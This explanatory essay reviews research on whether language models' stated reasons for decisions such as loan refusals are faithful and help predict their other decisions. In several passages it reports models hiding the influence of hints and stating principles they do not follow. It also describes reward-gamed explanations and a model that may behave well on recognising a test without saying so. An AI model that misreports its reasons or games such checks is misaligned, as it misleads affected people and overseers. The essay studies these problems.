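Training may help. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on records of which edits had changed their behaviour, and both became much better at predicting the effect of new edits. They also trained a model on the records of a different model, and it predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did after the same training. This suggests that the improvement came from the records and not from any inside view. Other researchers have reported that models do predict themselves better than outsiders can.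 *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute, including the objection that a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself more than any other model does. (Reasons in ordinary prose may be more useful than flips, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help observers predict a model's answers to related questions.)

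### Searching from outside

A lender can also search for a flip without relying on the model's own account. For text, the usual programs swap key words, such as "terrible" for "great", and test each version. Every flip found this way is valid for the run that produced it, but the search takes many runs.

Mayne and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 runs per model to map each of their tasks. Real applications have far more possible versions, and the number is unlimited when they include free text. Running each input 30 times would take 57,600 runs even for the income task. A lender therefore has to search selectively.

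Karvonen and colleagues use a second language model to choose the edits. It takes the prompt and the surprising answer, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in the new responses. A typical investigation tries 5 to 15 edits, with 30 responses each in the more careful version, and costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model. With a cheaper model, it cost less than 10% as much. This would be affordable for a lender answering a complaint about a refused mortgage, but less so for a phone company that refuses thousands of €10 contracts.

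The investigator also writes a summary of what caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of these summaries are probably partly wrong, and they base their evaluations only on the measured effects of the edits. A lender should likewise tell the applicant which change it tried and what happened. Because the method looks for an informative change rather than the smallest one, it can show that an applicant's wording mattered, but not how small a change would have flipped the decision.

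The two approaches also work well together. A language model that can choose any flip nearly always produces a valid one, even if it is far too large. A program can then undo the change one step at a time, as long as the outcome stays flipped. If o3 turns a small house into the largest one in the data, there are at most 29 single steps to undo. If a bigger house never gets a lower answer, the program needs at most 33 runs, or about 1,000 if it repeats each one 30 times. The result is irreducible, though not necessarily the smallest flip. The method works even though the model can't locate its own boundary, because the model's suggestion is only a starting point.

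## Whether a language model's stated reasons predict its other decisions

When a language model refuses a woman a loan and she asks why, it will usually give reasons, perhaps her missed payments and modest income, rather than a specific change that would have reversed the decision. One run of the model is enough to check such a change, but the reasons are harder to check. If they are the real reasons, though, they should apply beyond her case, as Schauer argued, and help a reader predict what the model will decide about a similar applicant.

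*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, measures whether a language model's stated reasons help predict its other decisions. Every model tested gave explanations that, on average, made its other answers easier to predict. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study with less favourable results, which found language models unable to locate their own decision boundaries.

### Guessing the next answer

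In one version of the test, a language model is given a description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model is given the same description, the first model's answer and a description of a similar patient. It guesses what the first model will answer about the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model about the similar patient and check both guesses.

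The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the explanations remove 12 of its 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 40%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the guesses worse.

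The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven data sets. Six were tables covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, incomes, staff turnover and bank marketing, and the seventh was a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the tables, the second case was another record from the same data that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible combinations. An earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, produced an executive on an entry-level salary.

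They tested 18 models, including some of the leading ones of the time, and averaged the results over five observers. These are five of the 18:

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
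| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first row has the lowest score in the study, and the second has the highest. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, so size seems to matter only up to a point. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. In the Qwen 3 family, the short explanations written for users helped observers more than the model's full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

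The observers in this study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used human observers, and its results were positive too, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

### Whether any explanation would do

An explanation might help the observer without reflecting anything particular to the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible account of why an employee is likely to quit will mention short service and low pay. To test for this, the researchers gave the observer an explanation by a model from a different family that had reached the same answer.

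In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models made different predictions about a second, similar employee, who had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted each model's answer about her correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

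On average, the GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the observers' errors, and explanations from other families removed 31.7%. Across the five families, explanations from other families provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of a model's own. Observers could therefore have learned most of the same things from another capable model's explanations. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points are the evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, but they compared models trained to predict the effects of edits, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

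Part of the benefit also came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict that an answer would change when it stayed the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Explanations helped better observers less, removing about 34% of the errors of Qwen3-32B, the weakest observer, and about 23% of those of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest.

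Some errors were unavoidable because a model's answers can vary between runs. The researchers asked two models the same questions many times and calculated the score from always guessing the model's most common answer to each question. For Qwen3-32B, this highest possible score was 77.8% and the actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only a minority of the shortfall from a perfect score.

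### Explanations that mislead

Explanations reduced the observers' errors by an average of 42.8% on the diabetes data, but by only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Six of the 18 models had clearly negative scores on the dilemmas, meaning their explanations increased the observers' errors. Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased them by 30%.

In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that a car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so it killed the men both times and did not consistently apply the principle it had stated. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

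The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for the best model on this measure and 15.1% for the worst. The label is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong even without the explanation.

On the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second person differed in sex, race or age, but were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation. This average result is reassuring for anyone worried that misleading explanations conceal the use of sex or race. In one case, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although its prediction changed when those entries did.

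The measure can also penalise an honest explanation. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the question required a choice. If that was true, no better explanation existed, but it gave the observer no basis for predicting the model's other decisions.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Another kind of test checks for influences that an explanation leaves out. Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that models often followed the hint and then gave a plausible argument that never mentioned it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes even earlier work in which trivial changes to a prompt led a model to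 give directly contradictory explanations.

Later researchers inserted single words, changed whole concepts, or reversed a comparison so that "is A less than B?" became "is B greater than A?". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests based on misleading hints are becoming less useful because newer models increasingly resist the hints. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of a model's reasoning. Hints still affect some models, however. Those that Hase and Potts used for training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions 35% of the time.

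A measure that counts only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer would give a perfect score to a model that mentioned the hint in every explanation, even if the hint usually made no difference. The Phi-CCT score, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by also counting the cases where the hint didn't change the answer.

Suppose a tester adds "a colleague thinks we should refuse this one" to 100 loan files that a language model would otherwise approve. The tester chooses the files so that the sentence changes the decision in exactly half of them, then checks whether each explanation mentions the colleague:

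| | Colleague mentioned | Colleague not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 30 | 20 |
| Decision stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

The 20 in the top row are hidden influences, and the 10 below are mentions of something that had no effect. Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no facts:

(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

A perfect model would score 1. If the model had mentioned the colleague in 20 explanations from each row, it would score 0, because a mention would give the reader no information about whether the colleague's opinion had mattered.

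### Rewarding a model for disclosure

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the same idea to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C. Each model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Each model wrote 16 explanations per question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

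The training questions were about pairs of sentences and social situations. Cheah and colleagues then tested the models on new questions of the same kinds and on two unfamiliar tasks that also require common sense. The table gives the Phi-CCT scores:

| Model | Insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
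| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training worked well on familiar tasks, but only the models trained on opinions improved clearly on new ones, and Llama improved much less than Qwen. Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. Training on opinions raised Llama's score on random words from 0.05 to 0.18, while training on random words left its score on opinions almost unchanged. Cheah and colleagues reverse these two results in their discussion and treat the 0.18 as a sign that Llama had learned a general rule about disclosure, but their results table provides little evidence for this.

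Ordinary supervised training made models better at answering yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still left the insertion out when asked to explain a decision. A model may therefore fail to mention an influence that it can identify when asked about it directly.

Models can learn shortcuts to raise their reward, so Cheah and colleagues checked for two. The trained models didn't copy more of the question into their explanations, which would have made them more likely to mention an insertion. They did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to name something irrelevant, but they also give the reader less information.

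A worse problem, suggested by one of the published examples, is that an explanation can earn the full reward while contradicting the model's answer. The question was what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. After the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one of the options, Llama switched its answer to making sure that the directions were accurate. Its explanation was that Remy would carry on without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word, even though it didn't attribute any influence to that word.

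Cheah and colleagues are also unclear about which decisions they used for the final scores. In one place they write that they evaluated the trained models against those models' current decisions, and in another that they used the original model's. Before training, they recorded which insertions affected the model's decisions, but training may have changed that. If they used the original decisions, a high score shows that a trained model's explanations mention what influenced it before training.

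Hase and Potts trained larger models on the predictive test, rewarding reasoning that helped an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. When the reasoning misled the observer, the model rewrote it, for example to state that a hint such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion had influenced its answer, and was then trained on the new version. Hase and Potts aimed to make models disclose when they had followed the professor's opinion, not to stop them from following it.

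On questions with hints, this raised the observer's score by 35 points. The score combines the share of influenced answers the observer caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. On ordinary related questions without hints, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't extend to hints that an answer was wrong. The models seem to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, which is useful to an examiner who already suspects it.

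Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open explanations of their behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong. An applicant would probably find such an explanation more convincing than a vague one.

### Is faithfulness the right standard?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit the explanations language models give of themselves. One reason is that a model's answers can vary between runs, so a single changed answer proves little. Another is that removing a comma can change an answer, so testers can't assume that a model will treat similar inputs alike. The paper also objects to tests that delete or alter parts of the input, because a model may ignore the input and rely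 on what it learned in training, and an artificial input may cause odd behaviour unrelated to the original decision.

A language model's explanation of a decision may not be faithful to how it made that decision. The model produces the explanation by the same process as its answer and has no record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision.

One proposal is to judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, which its proponents call actionability. For instance, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to her. Researchers could then measure whether doctors who receive these arguments are more accurate, or override good advice less often, than doctors who don't.

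These objections are strong against tests that insert random words. Cheah and colleagues recorded each answer only once, at a temperature of zero, and a word like "tutorially" may change an answer only because it makes the sentence strange. The objections are weaker against the predictive test, which Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside in a footnote. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the effect of randomness, used existing records instead of damaged ones for its tables, and sometimes changed two features together. It also tried three versions of the prompt that gave the model different roles, such as assistant, physician and cardiologist. The scores stayed between 26% and 30%, though for only one model and three data sets.

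The predictive test also catches a model that ignores the input it gives as its reason. If a model predicts heart disease whatever the patient's cholesterol is, but gives cholesterol as its reason, an observer who believes it will guess its other predictions badly, and the score will fall. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an answer stays the same when its supposed cause is removed, that can be evidence against the explanation.

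Actionability is a better standard for the doctor's explanation than for the refused applicant's. The doctor can weigh the evidence herself, so an argument may help her even if it played no part in the model's answer. The applicant will use the explanation to change something and reapply, and the same model may decide her new application. Advice that doesn't predict that model's decisions is bad for her, even if it sounds sensible. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede much of this when they write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". They want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it, and they cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

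### One decision and the average

A regulator could use the predictive test to certify that a model's explanations of loan decisions reduce an observer's errors in predicting its other decisions by, say, a third. That would be worth knowing before a lender adopted the model. The result would apply only to the kind of application tested, since the same model can do well on diabetes and badly on moral dilemmas. It also would not show whether the explanation given to a particular applicant was misleading.

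The model's stated confidence helps an observer a little in judging how useful its explanation is. Across the 18 models, high-confidence explanations raised observers' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. This is odd, because the low-confidence answers were more often correct. The pattern was consistent for the commercial models but not for the smaller open ones, and even a confident explanation can mislead.

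Her lawyer could instead run the test on her decision alone, using applicants whose files closely resemble hers. A typical explanation raises an observer's accuracy from about 72% to 82%, or one extra correct guess in ten. With only ten similar files, that one extra guess could easily be luck, so the lawyer would need a hundred or more. But after running them all through the model, the lawyer would know how it treats people like her client and would no longer need the explanation to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their own evaluation, noting that anyone who can query the model can run the experiment directly.

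Those runs can still show that a stated reason is false if it is specific enough to imply an answer. One swapped dilemma refuted GPT-5.2's principle about active measures. "You missed a payment" is harder to refute, because a missed payment can count against every applicant who has one without deciding every case. Even if the model also refuses an otherwise identical applicant with a clean record, the missed payment may still have counted against the first applicant.

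Successful predictions, however many, cannot prove that the stated reason caused the decisions. If everyone in the tested files who lives on the coast speaks Swedish, an explanation that cites the address will predict the decisions just as well when the model is using the applicant's language. The lawyer would have to find or invent an applicant who has one trait but not the other and see what the model decides, which again tests the model rather than its explanation.

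Stated reasons would be most valuable where nobody can run that experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it recognised a test but didn't mention it. They also gave an observer three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none improved the observer's predictions over reading the conversation alone. Where the experiment can't be run, a good average score on checkable cases is indirect evidence at best. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether its results would hold for a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons. A lender could create that incentive by training its model to give reasons that customers don't contest.
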